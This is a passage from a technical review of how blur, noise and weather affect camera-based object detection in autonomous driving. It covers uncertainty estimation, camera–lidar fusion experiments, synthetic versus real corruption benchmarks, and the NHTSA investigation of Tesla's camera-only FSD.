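| Seeing Through Fog, dense fog | 77.4% | 81.5% |
| DSERT-RoLL, heavy rain | 64.2% | 81.3% |
| DSERT-RoLL, heavy snow | 85.3% | 95.3% |
| DSERT-RoLL, dense fog | 91.0% | 97.3% |
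| DSERT-RoLL, light rain | 60.3% | 77.6% |
| DSERT-RoLL, light snow | 51.3% | 81.0% |

With its original training, the monitor detected heavy rain in BDD100K only a little better than chance, even though the selection had removed the doubtful cases. Its AUROC of over 94% on corrupted KITTI images therefore doesn't carry over to kinds of degradation that were not in its training. Training with synthetic weather helped in every case, most of all for light snow in DSERT-RoLL and heavy rain in BDD100K, but it requires developers to anticipate the conditions the camera will encounter.

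The clear images probably contribute to the low value too. A clear BDD100K image may show a dark street through a dirty windscreen and look more degraded than one taken on a rainy afternoon. Clear and rainy images also differ in location, traffic and light, so some of the separation may not be due to image quality.

### Why a good score for foreign images is a poor one for blur

Oksuz and colleagues conclude that detectors are inherently strong at recognising foreign images, but Becker and colleagues found that the same kind of score, pooled the same way, worked poorly for recognising degraded ones. Among detectors trained on COCO, the confidence score had an AUROC of about 94% for foreign images but at most 78% for corrupted ones, even at level 5.

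The two results are compatible because the tests require different things. Every familiar image in the study by Oksuz and colleagues contains at least one object of a known class, and no foreign image contains any, so a score that shows whether the detector recognised anything is almost ideal for telling them apart. Some of the foreign images are also very easy to spot. For Faster R-CNN trained on COCO, the AUROC was 99.8% for house numbers but 83.7% for Objects365 photographs, which look more like the training images.

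The nearest cars in a corrupted street image usually remain recognisable, so the confidence scores of the three best detections may fall only slightly even when the detector misses every pedestrian in the background. Clean images also differ a great deal, and one of a distant van may well get a higher uncertainty than a blurred image of three nearby cars.

Suppose the pooled uncertainties of four clean images are 0.05, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.50, and blur raises each of them by 0.05. Although every image's uncertainty rises, the blurred image has the higher value in only 10 of the 16 possible pairs of a blurred and a clean image, an AUROC of 62.5%. A foreign image with an uncertainty of 0.80 would exceed all four clean images. The overlap between clean and blurred values also explains why Oksuz and colleagues could observe that pooled uncertainty shifts upwards with each level of corruption, while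 Becker and colleagues found it nearly useless for recognising a mildly corrupted image. A car never has the clean version of a blurred frame, but it could compare the frame with those from a second earlier, which would remove much of the variation between scenes.

### Degradation and failure

A warning about image quality is useful mainly if the detector performs badly on the images that trigger it. Becker and colleagues state that their score isn't a calibrated predictor of failure, since a detector can work well on some degraded images and fail on some clean ones.

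They checked the connection with 24 types of degradation at five levels each. For each of the 120 combinations, they compared the monitor's AUROC with the share of mAP that YOLOv10-m lost. The rank correlation was 0.85, so degradations that were easier to detect generally lowered mAP more. The linear correlation was only 0.41, because the AUROC can't rise much once it is near 100%, while the loss in mAP can continue to grow. Both correlations are based on averages over thousands of images, so they don't show that the score picks out the individual images on which the detector fails.

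The check also used the perceptual corruptions, for which the distance from the reference point mostly grows with the level. For ImageNet-C-style blur and noise, the distance often doesn't grow with the level. The table gives the rank correlation between the level and the mean distance. A value of 1 means the distance increases at every step, and −1 means it decreases at every step.

| Corruption | AUROC, level 1 | AUROC, level 5 | Rank correlation of level and distance |
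|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 99.9% | 99.9% | −0.90 |
| Shot noise | 99.6% | 99.9% | −0.70 |
| Defocus blur | 99.9% | 99.9% | −0.90 |
| Motion blur | 99.6% | 99.6% | 0.60 |
| Zoom blur | 99.1% | 99.2% | −0.80 |
| Snow | 82.9% | 99.3% | 0.90 |
| Brightness | 54.7% | 98.6% | 1.00 |

The monitor detects Gaussian noise almost perfectly, but stronger noise tends to give a slightly smaller distance. The alarm would therefore go off as reliably at level 1, where Mielke's detector lost 41% of its detections, as at level 5, where it lost 98%. A car that braked hard at every alarm would often do so unnecessarily, and one that ignored alarms with a small distance might ignore the worst frames.

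The confidence score is more directly related to detection quality. Oksuz and colleagues sorted clean and corrupted images into ten groups by pooled uncertainty, and AP fell steadily from the most certain group to the least certain, on BDD100K and on everyday photographs. So although the confidence score is worse at recognising degradation, it may still be useful for judging how well the detector is doing, and a car could reasonably use both scores. But part of the relation must come from image content, since even a sharp image gives low confidence scores and a low AP if it has only small, distant objects.

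A direct test would mark each image in which the detector missed a pedestrian, then measure how well each score ranks those images above the rest. It would also need images with blur in only part of the frame. Both studies applied motion blur to entire images, as if the camera had moved. When a pedestrian runs across the road in front of a stationary car, the blur may cover only a few hundred pixels of an otherwise sharp frame, and the three most certain detections may all be parked cars.

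## Experiments that weight the camera against other sensors by uncertainty

A car with a second sensor, such as lidar, can rely less on the camera and more on the other sensor when the image is blurred. The uncertainty estimates then affect the detections, so researchers can judge the estimates by whether detection improves.

### Combining two estimates of one edge

Suppose the rear edge of a car is at pixel 100. On a sharp image, the camera detector puts it at pixel 104 with a predicted σ of 4 pixels. A lidar detector, which converts its measurements to image positions, puts it at pixel 94 with a σ of 6. Inverse-variance weighting combines the two in three steps:

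1. Divide 1 by each variance, which gives 1/16 = 0.0625 for the camera and 1/36 = 0.0278 for the lidar.
2. Divide both results by their sum, 0.0903, to get weights of 0.69 and 0.31.
3. Take the weighted average: 0.69 · 104 + 0.31 · 94 = 100.9.

The combined variance is 1/0.0903 = 11.1, so the combined σ is 3.3 pixels, smaller than either sensor's. If the errors are independent and average zero, and both variances are correct, these weights minimize the expected squared error.

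Now suppose blur triples the camera's typical error, while the lidar's stays at 6 pixels. All values except the weights are in pixels.

| Image | Typical camera error | Camera's predicted σ | Camera's weight | Predicted σ after combining | Typical error after combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 4 | 4 | 69% | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Blurred, σ matches the error | 12 | 12 | 20% | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Blurred, σ too small | 12 | 5 | 59% | 3.8 | 7.5 |

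With a camera σ of 12 pixels, adding the blurred camera brings the error slightly below the lidar's 6 pixels. With a σ of 5, the camera keeps most of the weight, and the combined error rises to 7.5 pixels, twice the σ predicted for the combination. The camera's σ doesn't have to be exact, since any value above about 7.4 pixels makes the combination better than lidar alone in this example.

The weights depend only on the ratio of the two variances, so they don't change if both sensors' σ values are too large by the same factor. But if the camera's σ alone were too large by a factor of 2.6, roughly as EfficientDet's was on KITTI, the camera's weight on the sharp image would drop from 69% to 25%.

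### Moving boxes on KITTI

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Informative Data Selection with Uncertainty for Multi-modal Object Detection*, tested weighting the camera against lidar by uncertainty on KITTI. They ran one YOLOv3 detector on the camera image and another on a depth image made by projecting the lidar points onto the camera's view. Both detectors learned to predict a variance for each box coordinate through loss attenuation.

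The method pools the boxes from both detectors and starts with the most confident one. If a box from the other sensor overlaps it with an IoU of at least 0.45, the method replaces each coordinate with the average of the overlapping boxes, weighted by inverse variance. If the best match has an IoU of at least 0.7, the method averages only boxes that meet that higher threshold. If no box from the other sensor matches, it uses only boxes from the same sensor. The variances affect the boxes' coordinates but not their confidence scores, so a confident false detection from a noisy image can remain in the output.

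Zhang and colleagues trained on clean data, then added Gaussian noise, motion blur or frost from the Tübingen benchmark to one sensor at a time. The table gives mAP in per cent. The last two columns average the results for a degraded camera and a degraded depth image.

| Corruption | Camera alone | Both sensors, only camera degraded | Average, with uncertainty | Average, without uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
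| None | 76.3 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 78.6 |
| Gaussian noise, level 1 | 56.9 | 76.7 | 78.1 | 71.0 |
| Gaussian noise, level 5 | 0.3 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 39.8 |
| Motion blur, level 1 | 60.7 | 76.3 | 77.7 | 73.1 |
| Motion blur, level 5 | 6.3 | 76.5 | 73.2 | 48.8 |
| Frost, level 1 | 40.3 | 74.8 | 76.0 | 62.3 |
| Frost, level 5 | 7.2 | 76.8 | 75.9 | 47.3 |

The combined system scored far higher than the degraded camera alone. But the depth detector alone scored 80.9 on clean depth images, higher than the combined system in all 15 tests with a degraded camera, so ignoring the camera would have gained about four to six points. For pedestrians, the gap reached 11 points under level 2 Gaussian noise (65.6 for the combined system against 76.5 for depth alone).

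The combination also did better at level 5, the strongest noise, than at level 2, where its mAP was 74.5. One likely reason is that the camera detector finds almost nothing at level 5 and so adds few bad boxes. At level 2 it still adds many, which would reduce accuracy if their variances were understated or the false detections were confident. *SARFusion* (2026) describes a system that can avoid such mixing by choosing camera, lidar or a combination for each object.

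The baseline without uncertainty is a much weaker comparison than it looks. Zhang and colleagues describe it as randomly dropping half of the boxes before removing duplicates. Its published scores equal the plain average of the single-sensor scores. For level 5 Gaussian noise, the camera detector scored 76.34 on clean input and 0.28 on noisy input, and the depth detector scored 80.94 and 1.69. These four scores average to the reported 39.81. The baseline therefore performs no better than picking a sensor at random. Ordinary non-maximum suppression over all the boxes would often keep the clean sensor's boxes and might do much better, so the 36-point gap doesn't measure the value of uncertainty.

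### Changing confidence scores in fog and under attack

Lou, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Encoded Multi-Modal Fusion for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, used uncertainty to adjust confidence scores instead of box positions. They combined the camera detector RetinaNet with a lidar detector that outputs 3D boxes. Each detector estimated uncertainty from ten dropout passes and a predicted variance.

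The experiments first compared the average uncertainty of true and false detections in clear KITTI scenes, KITTI scenes under an adversarial attack (tiny pixel changes calculated to mislead the camera detector), and clear and densely foggy scenes from Seeing Through Fog. Within the same scenes, false detections generally had much higher class and box uncertainty than true ones. The attack and fog usually raised uncertainty, especially for false detections.

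Lidar was less reliable in this respect. On Seeing Through Fog, its true detections could have higher class entropy than its false ones, because a box with a very low probability of being a car also has low entropy. In dense fog, the box uncertainty of the camera's false detections rose considerably, while the lidar's fell slightly, even though fog degrades lidar too. A simple weighting by uncertainty would then give the lidar too much weight. The two sensors' box uncertainties were also on different scales, because the camera's boxes are in pixels and the lidar's have positions, dimensions and a rotation angle in 3D space.

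Lou and colleagues therefore use neural networks to learn the weighting. A small network for each sensor processes that sensor's confidence scores and uncertainties, and another network uses both outputs to assign new confidence scores. An existing method, CLOCs, then combines the detections. The table lists AP for cars of medium difficulty, with and without the added networks, for two lidar detectors (SECOND and PointPillars).

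| Test scenes | SECOND, without | SECOND, with | PointPillars, without | PointPillars, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, clear | 81.9 | 81.9 | 81.8 | 80.5 |
| KITTI, attacked camera | 77.7 | 77.8 | 75.4 | 77.8 |
| KITTI, dazzled camera | 78.3 | 81.8 | 78.3 | 80.3 |
| Seeing Through Fog, clear | 48.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 45.5 |
| Seeing Through Fog, dense fog | 31.9 | 35.5 | 27.8 | 37.2 |
| Seeing Through Fog, snow | 41.1 | 44.3 | 40.2 | 40.3 |

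The gain in fog is large and did not require foggy training images, although the fog test has only 88 scenes. The dazzled images have an artificial bright spot with a radius of 112 pixels. None of the tests covers blur or sensor noise.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from uncertainty. With SECOND, the added networks raised the score by 3.6 points in fog, but removing either the class or the box uncertainty lowered it by at most 0.8. On dazzled images, the gain was 3.5 points and the largest drop was 0.2. Each uncertainty may compensate for the loss of the other, but Lou and colleagues never removed both while keeping the added networks. They also retrained the detectors for the version with uncertainty and let it keep overlapping boxes with an IoU of up to 0.7 before fusion, compared with 0.5 for the baseline.

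### Uncertainty maps from a vision-language model

In *CRUISE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the driving dataset aiMotive to test a more recent system that combines camera, lidar and radar. The system converts each sensor's data into a feature map of the scene from above. It then calculates how far the features in each cell are from the most similar features at the same position in a stored quarter of the training examples. A vision-language model, originally built to find defects in industrial products, refines these distances into an uncertainty map.

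The system multiplies the features by 1 minus the uncertainty, which suppresses uncertain regions. It also gives each sensor an overall weight that falls as its uncertainty rises. This weighting is fairly mild, since with the published settings a camera with the maximum uncertainty of 1 still gets 18% of the weight when the lidar and radar both score 0, compared with a third when all three sensors are equally uncertain.

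Wang and colleagues compared the system with four earlier uncertainty methods on the same base detector. PostNet and LDU estimate how unfamiliar the features are. InfMCD and InfNoise apply dropout or noise to a trained network and measure how much its output changes.

| Method | AP, motion blur | Mean AP, four corruptions | Seconds per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 60.4 | 62.0 | not given |
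| LDU | 62.1 | 63.9 | 0.55 |
| InfMCD | 62.0 | 63.5 | 0.60 |
| InfNoise | 62.6 | 64.0 | 0.62 |
| CRUISE | 66.0 | 65.9 | 0.70 |

The method beats the best earlier method by 3.4 points under motion blur, but by only 0.5 with over-exposure and lidar noise. When Wang and colleagues replaced the refined map with the raw distances, the mean AP fell to 63.6, slightly below the best earlier methods, so the refinement seems to account for the whole advantage. They do not report how strong the blur was, and their description of the test images mentions Gaussian blur instead of motion blur.

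### Whether 0.7 seconds is fast enough

At 50 km/h, a car travels 9.7 metres in 0.70 seconds. Braking hard from that speed takes about 12 metres, so the delay nearly doubles the stopping distance. A camera running at 30 frames per second would record 21 new frames during that delay. At the speed measured on a single RTX 3090 graphics card, the system is too slow for emergency braking.

The system takes 0.67 seconds even without the language model, and the earlier methods take almost as long, so the language model is not the main cause of the delay. Faster hardware and a faster base detector would help more than removing it. *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.075 seconds per frame for a camera-lidar detector with inverse-variance weighting, running on an A100, a data-centre processor. A car at 50 km/h travels about one metre in that time.

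A slow system could also run in the background and send updated sensor weights to a fast detector. This might work for a dirty or defocused lens, which stays that way for a while. But motion blur can come and go between two frames, so the weights would often arrive too late.

### Separating uncertainty from the other causes of a gain

Much of the robustness comes from having a second sensor. In the results Narayanan and colleagues list for nuScenes-C, a corrupted version of nuScenes, motion blur cut the mAP of the camera-only BEVFormer from 41.7 to 19.8. TransFusion and BEVFusion, which combine camera and lidar without estimating uncertainty, lost only 2.0 and 3.7 points. MambaFusion lost 1.1 points (74.9 to 73.8), but it also uses eight successive frames and was trained with a sensor randomly switched off. Either could explain its small advantage. Narayanan and colleagues tested MambaFusion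 without the uncertainty term in its training loss only on clean data, where removing the term lowered the score by 0.7 points.

A system can also resist camera noise by always favouring lidar. Zhang and colleagues tested a version that mixed the two sensors' features with weights fixed after training. It scored 83.2 with a noisy camera but 19.8 with noisy depth images. A test that degrades only the camera can't distinguish such a system from one that lowers the camera's weight when necessary. This test is also easier, because *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) found that corrupted lidar reduced accuracy much more than corrupted camera images did.

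*UP-Fuse* (Mohan, Drews and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest attempt to separate the causes, though on a different task, assigning every lidar point to a class and, where relevant, an individual object. On ordinary nuScenes data, lidar alone scored 74.9 on a measure of how well the system finds and outlines objects. Adding the camera raised the score to 79.6. Training on degraded images then lowered it to 78.9, and weighting the camera by uncertainty raised it to 80.7.

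Mohan and colleagues also tested the systems with the camera switched off. Three other systems, retrained with the same simulated camera failures as UP-Fuse, scored 4.2 to 5.0 points below their own lidar-only versions, while UP-Fuse scored only 1.2 points below. This suggests that training on failures is not enough to make a system robust to losing the camera. However, the other systems differ from UP-Fuse in more than how they handle uncertainty, so other design differences may explain part of the gap.

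The table shows which studies tested the alternatives.

| Study | Lidar without the camera | Same system without uncertainty weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | yes | no, the baseline matches an average of single-sensor scores |
| Lou and colleagues | no | only one of two uncertainty measures removed at a time |
| Wang and colleagues | no | yes, on data pooled over several corruptions |
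| Narayanan and colleagues | yes | no, only the loss term removed, on clean data |
| Mohan and colleagues | yes | yes, but only on ordinary data |

In the ablation by Wang and colleagues, weighting sensors by uncertainty raised AP by 5.1 points on corrupted data and 5.8 points on ordinary data. The ordinary data include night and rain, when the sensors also differ in reliability, but because the gain was no larger under corruption, it is weak evidence that the weights respond specifically to blur. A more direct test would leave the trained network unchanged and give each blurred image another image's uncertainty map. If detection hardly got worse, the gain would have to come from something other than the uncertainty estimates.

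## Synthetic corruption compared with real weather, real cameras and road incidents

Nearly all the blur and noise in the experiments described so far came from a few software packages that alter finished images. In a car, blur arises in the lens or during the exposure, and noise arises in the sensor, before the camera produces an image. Driving also involves glare, dust and dirty windscreens, which are not among the 15 standard corruptions. A detector could therefore do well in a corruption benchmark and badly on the road, or the reverse.

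### How strong a severity level is

To find out how much each severity level changes an image, Becker and colleagues compared corrupted COCO photographs with the originals, using three measures.

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends on the mean squared change in pixel value (MSE). For values between 0 and 1, it is

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

A typical change of 0.1 gives 20 decibels (dB) and a change of 0.2 gives 14, so lower values mean more damage.

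Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images and equals 1 if they are identical. Without two small constants that prevent division by zero, it is

SSIM = [2μₓμᵧ / (μₓ² + μᵧ²)] · [2σₓᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where μ is a window's mean brightness, σ² its variance, and σₓᵧ the covariance between the two images. If blur halves the contrast in a window and leaves the mean alone, the left factor stays at 1 and the right one becomes 2 · 0.5 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

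The third measure, learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), runs both images through a trained neural network and measures how far apart their feature maps are. Its weights come from people's judgements of which images look alike. The score is 0 for identical images and rises as the images differ more.

The table gives measured values for one type of noise, one type of motion blur and two operations that are both called Gaussian blur.

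| Corruption | Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise (ImageNet-C) | PSNR (dB) | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| | LPIPS | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Motion blur (ImageNet-C) | PSNR (dB) | 23.8 | 21.8 | 20.2 | 19.1 | 18.5 |
| | LPIPS | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Gaussian blur (ImageNet-C) | PSNR (dB) | 27.5 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 21.9 | 20.8 |
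| | LPIPS | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Gaussian blur (perceptual set) | PSNR (dB) | 50.0 | 35.6 | 27.4 | 24.2 | 21.3 |
| | LPIPS | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.49 |

By both measures, the strongest motion blur changes an image about as much as Gaussian noise between levels 2 and 3. From level 1 to level 5, the typical change in pixel value nearly quadruples for the noise but less than doubles for the motion blur.

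Two corruptions with the same measured strength can still do different amounts of harm. Mielke's YOLOv8n kept only 15% of its detections under level 5 motion blur, compared with 41% under level 2 noise and 22% under level 3 noise. If Mielke used the standard settings, the blur did more harm than the noise, even though the noise changed the images more. Becker and colleagues describe their measures as descriptive, not predictive. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, the correlation between SSIM and the share of its score that Faster R-CNN kept on PASCAL VOC was 0.48. This correlation has the expected sign, unlike the one for raw pixel change, but SSIM accounts for less than a quarter of the variation.

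The perceptual version of Gaussian blur is about two levels milder than the ImageNet-C version for most of the range. Its level 3 is close to ImageNet-C level 1, and its level 4 is close to level 2. At level 1, the perceptual set's Gaussian blur and motion blur both appear to leave the image unchanged. This probably explains why the same team's degradation monitor did no better than chance at recognising these two blurs at that level.

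Five other operations in the perceptual set, including its impulse noise, have a PSNR of 50 dB at every level. Becker and colleagues attribute this value to unchanged images or to a limit of the measure. It occurs in 29 of the set's 120 combinations of operation and level. If the monitor study used the same code, its rank correlation of 0.85 between the monitor's AUROC and the loss in mAP is partly trivial, because an unchanged image gives an AUROC of 50% and no loss in mAP.

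The measurements also have problems. The strongest JPEG compression in the perceptual set has a PSNR of 0.5 dB, which would mean that most pixels had flipped between nearly black and nearly white. SSIM also seems to be scaled differently in different sets. The two Gaussian blurs at level 5 have closely matching PSNR and LPIPS values, but the distance from perfect similarity (1 − SSIM) is 0.032 for one and 0.393 for the other. PSNR and LPIPS are therefore safer for comparing blurs across the sets.

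Higher severity levels don't always degrade images more, even within ImageNet-C. Glass blur has a slightly better PSNR at level 4 (21.3 dB) than at level 3 (20.9 dB). Becker and colleagues report that some detectors hold up fairly well over the five standard levels but deteriorate sharply beyond them, so a good score at level 5 doesn't guarantee good performance under more severe corruption.

None of the three measures works on a real rainy frame, because each needs the undamaged original for comparison. They therefore can't be used to determine whether a given BDD100K image corresponds to level 1 or level 4. A measure that needs no original, such as BRISQUE, could give a rough estimate, but it has the weaknesses on small regions described earlier.

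### Noise that starts in the sensor

Becker and colleagues classify degradations by their visible effect and by whether they start in the environment, the lens and sensor, the camera's image processing, or data transfer. The distinction matters because degradations that look the same, as can happen with noise, can have different causes and behave differently.

A camera sensor counts photons. Each pixel usually sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour, so the camera estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. It then balances the colours, brightens the darker parts, smooths out some of the noise and often compresses the result. ImageNet-C adds its noise after all these steps, independently to every pixel.

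Filling in the colours spreads each random error to neighbouring pixels, so real noise tends to form small blotches. Averaging removes these less effectively than noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. Halving the width and height of a real night frame would therefore reduce its noise by less than the half given in the earlier example.

Cameras brighten the image after capture, which changes where the noise is worst. A common brightening curve raises each value between 0 and 1 to the power 1/2.2. If a sensor pixel counts 1,000 photons at full brightness, the photon noise in the finished picture has a standard deviation of about 0.015 where the brightness is 0.5 and about 0.018 where it is 0.1. ImageNet-C's shot noise, set to match at a brightness of 0.5, gives only 0.007 at 0.1. A pedestrian's dark coat would have more than twice as much noise in the real picture as in the simulated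 one. Electronic noise in the sensor makes the difference larger, because it matters most where there is little light.

Strong noise reduction can also smear the grain and wipe out fine texture. A night frame may then look blurred even though nothing moved and the lens was in focus, and training a detector on added Gaussian noise would help little with such a frame.

### Blur that depends on distance

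ImageNet-C's motion blur smears the whole image by the same amount. On a road, the smear depends on what is moving and how far away it is. If an object moves sideways at speed v during an exposure of length t, at distance Z, its smear in a camera like KITTI's is about

720 · v · t / Z pixels

For a car driving straight ahead, a stationary object's smear is its distance from the image centre in pixels multiplied by v · t / Z. The table gives both for an exposure of 1/50 second, which is plausible at dusk, and adds the smear from a turn.

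| Movement | Nearby object | Distant object |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing at 1.5 metres per second | 2.2 pixels (10 metres away) | 0.4 pixels (50 metres away) |
| Car driving straight at 50 km/h | 22 pixels (5 metres ahead, 400 pixels from the centre) | 0.3 pixels (50 metres ahead, 50 pixels from the centre) |
| Car turning at 20 degrees per second | 5 pixels | 5 pixels |

Only the blur from the turn resembles the benchmark's. A smear of 5 pixels covers most of the 7-pixel width of the pedestrian at 50 metres, so the earlier conclusion that blur does most harm to distant pedestrians holds for turns, and for vibration that tilts the camera. On a straight road, the distant pedestrian stays sharp while the parked car at the kerb is badly smeared, but the car is large, so a detector may well find it anyway. This suggests that uniform motion blur exaggerates the harm from ordinary straight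 driving.

Zoom blur looks more like forward motion, but it also ignores distance. Its mildest level enlarges everything by up to 10%. At 50 km/h and the same exposure, that is about right for an object 3 metres away but about 18 times too much for one 50 metres away.

Defocus corruption is realistic in blurring the image uniformly, but it applies too much blur. With a lens opening of 2.5 millimetres, a KITTI-like camera would have to focus 30 centimetres away to blur distant objects into the 6-pixel discs of level 1, and 9 centimetres away to reach level 5. A camera set up for the road doesn't focus that close unless its lens has shifted or something else has gone wrong, so defocus results are best read as tests of a camera fault. A camera with more pixels per degree would reach the same disc size with a smaller focus error.

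### Faults that combine and faults that last

Most benchmarks apply one corruption at a time, as Becker and colleagues did in their main experiments to isolate the effect of severity. But a camera that lengthens its exposure at dusk gets motion blur, and if it also amplifies the signal, it gets noise in the same frame.

When researchers combine blur and noise, they should apply the blur first, because light passes through the lens before it reaches the sensor. If a program adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.18 to an already blurred image, all the noise remains. If it adds the noise first and then applies level 1 defocus blur, each pixel becomes an average over about 28 others. The noise's standard deviation then drops to 0.03, which leaves hardly any grain, though the blur is nearly the same.

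These tests also omit changes over time. Becker and colleagues list several faults that occur only in video, such as flickering light, an autofocus that keeps readjusting, and dropped frames, but their experiments use still images. Almost every result on corrupted images described so far also comes from still images.

For a car, the duration of a fault can matter more than its strength. Suppose blur makes a detector miss a pedestrian in half of all frames. A test on separate still images would give the same recall whether those misses were scattered or consecutive. If each frame is independent, the detector misses the pedestrian in five frames in a row only about 3% of the time, and tracking software can bridge the shorter gaps. If the cause is a smeared lens, the misses are likely to be consecutive, and the detector could miss the pedestrian in all five frames nearly half the time.

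### Real rain, snow and darkness in BDD100K

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* tested whether robustness to synthetic corruption carries over to real conditions by training Faster R-CNN on clear BDD100K images and testing it on clear, rainy and snowy ones. A separate experiment trained on daytime images and tested on day and night. Both experiments also included training on stylised images alone and on original and stylised images together, as in the paper's synthetic tests. All figures are AP in per cent.

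| Training images | Clear | Rainy | Snowy | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.8 | 27.6 | 23.6 | 30.0 | 21.5 |
| Stylised | 20.9 | 21.0 | 18.7 | 24.0 | 16.8 |
| Both | 27.7 | 28.0 | 24.2 | 30.0 | 22.5 |

Rain barely changed the score of the detector trained on ordinary images, while snow lowered it by 15% and darkness by 28%. The corruptions in the Cityscapes test had lowered the same type of detector's score by two thirds. The team notes that images tagged as rainy often show only wet roads, so the smaller losses don't show that real weather is mild.

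The team concludes that robustness to synthetic and natural corruptions is connected, because training on both kinds of images helped in every case. The direction of the effect supports this, but the gains were much smaller on natural corruptions. Adding stylised images raised AP by 5.0 points on corrupted Cityscapes images, but by only 0.4 in rain, 0.6 in snow and 1.0 at night. The weather subsets had 725 images each, and the team reports no repeated training runs, so differences of half a point could be partly due to chance.

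The night results also show that a detector can become more robust to synthetic corruption without becoming more robust at night. Training only on stylised images raised the share of its clean score that the detector kept under synthetic corruption from 33.4% to 51.5%, but lowered the share it kept at night from 71.7% to 70.0%.

The largest gain among the "natural" tests was on Foggy Cityscapes, whose fog is artificial. Researchers rendered the fog so that contrast falls with distance by the factor exp(−β · distance). In the thickest version, β is 0.02 per metre, so an object keeps 82% of its contrast at 10 metres and 37% at 50 metres.

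| Training images | No fog | β = 0.005 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.4 | 30.2 | 25.1 | 18.7 |
| Stylised | 28.5 | 26.2 | 24.7 | 22.5 |
| Both | 36.3 | 32.2 | 29.9 | 26.2 |

Here the combined training raised the score by up to 7.5 points. The simulated fog is more realistic than most corruptions because it takes distance into account, but the result still compares one kind of simulation with another. The evidence from photographs of real weather covers one type of detector trained on three training sets, with small differences between them. That evidence makes some link plausible but is far too limited to predict a road score from a benchmark score.

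### Harsher weather, and why it is not a test of blur

DAWN is a harsher dataset of 1,000 road images taken in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (Saikia, Schmid and Brox, 2021) used it only for testing, alongside the Tübingen subsets of BDD100K. DAWN averages only 250 images per condition and has no clear images from the same cameras and places, so a low score could also reflect unfamiliar streets, vehicles or cameras.

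Saikia and colleagues group corruptions by the spatial frequencies they affect in an image. Noise and blur mainly affect high frequencies, meaning edges, textures and other details that change within a few pixels. Fog and low contrast mainly affect low frequencies, the gradual differences in brightness over large areas. Improving robustness to one group can reduce robustness to the other.

They showed this with image classifiers on a 100-class version of ImageNet. During training, they penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring cells in the network's earliest feature maps, which made the network rely less on fine detail. The mean error on corrupted images fell from 40.9% to 35.9%, and the network improved on all the corruptions that affect high frequencies. But it got worse in fog and under changes in brightness and contrast, and its error on clean images rose from 11.8% to 14.8%.

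As a remedy, they averaged the predictions of two networks, one trained with added noise and blur and the other with altered contrast. This improved classification and detection, including on real driving images. The remedy also shows that a test in fog is a poor substitute for a test in blur. A detector could do well on DAWN's fog because it handles low contrast, and still fail on a blurred or noisy frame.

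The real-weather tests therefore provide little evidence on the effects of blur and noise, where this subject needs it most. Neither BDD100K nor DAWN records how much blur or noise an image contains. Wang, Yao and Shi came closer by testing detection on 160 images chosen for real blur or poor exposure, but they did not measure uncertainty.

### What artificial corruption does better

Despite these weaknesses, artificial corruption allows controlled tests that aren't possible with real images. A researcher can blur the same image of a car by increasing amounts while the street, traffic and light stay unchanged, and another team can repeat the test exactly. No dataset of real weather offers this, because a camera can't record the same moment both with and without blur. Two cameras side by side, one with a long exposure, would come close.

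Synthetic corruption also has better labels, because annotators drew them on the clean image and so included pedestrians that the blur later hides. In a real night image, the annotator may overlook the same dark figure that the detector misses, and the evaluation then counts no error. Even in daylight, the relabelling of 97 KITTI images described earlier found 430 missing boxes. Scores on real bad-weather images may therefore be too high, perhaps more so as visibility worsens. Synthetic corruption loses this advantage with elastic distortion and the motion blur in imagecorruptions, which both move the image content but not the labels.

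More realistic simulation would reduce the trade-off. A program could convert an image back to approximate photon counts, blur each object according to its distance and movement, add noise, and repeat the camera's processing. KITTI's laser scans supply some of the distances. The resulting images would keep their original labels, and the amount of blur would be known exactly, but they would contain only the effects that someone thought to include.

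### The US investigation of Tesla's cameras

Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), uses only cameras to perceive the road and requires driver supervision. In October 2024 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. NHTSA wanted to know whether FSD could detect and respond to reduced visibility, whether there had been other similar crashes, and what Tesla's updates had changed.

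NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports the results of this preliminary evaluation, which identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. When Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, it added software to detect when camera visibility was too poor. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

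Tesla began to develop an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also has doubts about the updated version and is looking at six more recent incidents. In March 2026, NHTSA extended the investigation from about 2.4 million to 3.2 million vehicles and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which it has to do before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*).

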